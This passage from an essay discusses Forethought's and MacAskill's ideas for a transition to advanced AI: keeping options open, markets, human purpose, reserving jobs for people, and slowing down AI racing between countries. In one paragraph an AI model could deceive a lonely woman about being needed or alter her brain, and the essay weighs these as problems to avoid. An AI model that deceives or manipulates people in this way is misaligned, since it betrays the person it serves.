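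- put responsible people in charge of the main decisions

Critics can fairly complain that viatopia is too vague to guide action. Almost everyone wants better arguments and fewer wars, and someone who favors piecemeal reform could support most of this list. The idea makes a difference mainly when people must give something up now to keep a choice open later, such as by leaving outer space unclaimed. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that "we" can't steer anywhere, because most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where to go. Another doubted there would be enough public will to slow down.

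Markets might do as well with less planning. Governments would let people trade, tax activities that harm others, and prevent monopolies, including any monopoly on advanced AI. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But that can be true even if one person owns everything and billions are destitute, so this plan also needs redistribution and a government willing to carry it out. It could work well for harms that voters already recognise, but would do much less for digital minds if neither voters nor customers think those minds matter.

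Keeping options open also has drawbacks. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so delaying a cure by even one year could mean millions more deaths. A society can also wait too long to commit. Nobody becomes a surgeon without giving up other possible careers, and humanity could likewise miss out on some achievements if it kept its options open for ever, as another of the newsletter's readers hoped it would.

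### Asking AI for a purpose

Better institutions and more time to think might still leave people without purpose. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant that nobody needs her and asks for something worth doing. It could set her an absorbing challenge, but she wanted somebody to need the result. It could let her neighbour's roof leak until she mended it, but then the neighbour would have to live with the leak for her sake, and she would feel foolish if she found out why it had been left. It could deceive her about how much people rely on her, or alter her brain so that she no longer minded.

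An AI assistant that helps people find purpose could even make the problem worse. People have always found purposes for one another, as when a teacher notices a talent or a friend asks a favour. If an assistant does this better, people lose one more way of being useful to each other. That adds to their deep redundancy, the loss of nearly all practical need for human effort.

The assistant can still help her find people who already need her in particular, such as by telling her that her father is lonely or that a local choir is short of altos. But it can't make strangers depend on her while it is available to do the same job better, unless she and the strangers agree not to use it.

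### Reserving work for people

A society could make such an agreement by reserving some kinds of work for people. It might decide that only people may teach young children, sit on juries or care for the dying. Reserved work would let people be useful to strangers, which games can't do.

But if machines diagnose illness better than human doctors, reserving diagnosis for doctors would kill patients. Reserving jobs for humans therefore suits work where people value the human presence, or where a worse result does little harm. Even then, the work may not feel useful to the people doing it. New Jersey keeps petrol station attendants in jobs by forbidding drivers to pump their own petrol, but attendants may take little comfort from work they know only a law makes necessary.

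Reserving some jobs for humans could protect people's influence as well as their purpose, especially if soldiers and police still had to be human and could refuse orders. But soldiering is one of the hardest jobs to reserve, because a country with human soldiers could lose a war to one with machines. Juries would be much easier to keep human, since doing so gives other countries no advantage.

The Amish refuse many labour-saving machines, partly so that they keep depending on one another, and about 400,000 of them now live in North America. But a much larger society defends them and protects their property, and expensive farmland has pushed many Amish men into workshops and factories. If AI-run firms bid land prices up much further, a community like this might need subsidies or protected territory to survive.

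### A slower transition

A slower transition would give those in the middle of their careers time to adapt, though it wouldn't keep people useful for ever. It would also give voters more time to secure their influence while employers and governments still need them, and to notice value drift before anyone could lock in the results. Forethought suggests limiting how many chips or power stations countries build each year, and requiring people to supervise work done by robots.

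Competition makes these failures difficult to correct, because each country may want to race while the others go slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each gain 3 points a year if both go slowly and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 points and the other gets nothing. If one country cheats by racing and its rival starts racing a year later, the cheat has 7 points after three years, instead of the 9 it would have had by going slowly with its rival. Cooperation therefore leaves each country better off if countries catch cheats quickly and the contest continues. If a one-year lead gave permanent superiority, the cheat would never face retaliation.

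MacAskill is moderately hopeful because he thinks political leaders would fear an economy that doubled every six months, and spies would probably discover a country that was racing. Power stations and chip factories are also easy to see, although software improvements are much harder to monitor. He adds that when AI has made the world enormously rich, a guaranteed 80 percent of the wealth is much better for a country than an 80 percent chance of all of it and a 20 percent chance of nothing.

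A country or coalition with a long lead could also slow down without an agreement, because it could pause and still stay ahead. But the leader might become powerful enough to rule everyone else. MacAskill therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a leading country that divides power among several companies and has strong protections against a coup. If a slowdown left one government in control of all advanced AI, people would have less power to change its decisions, even though they would have more time to object to them.
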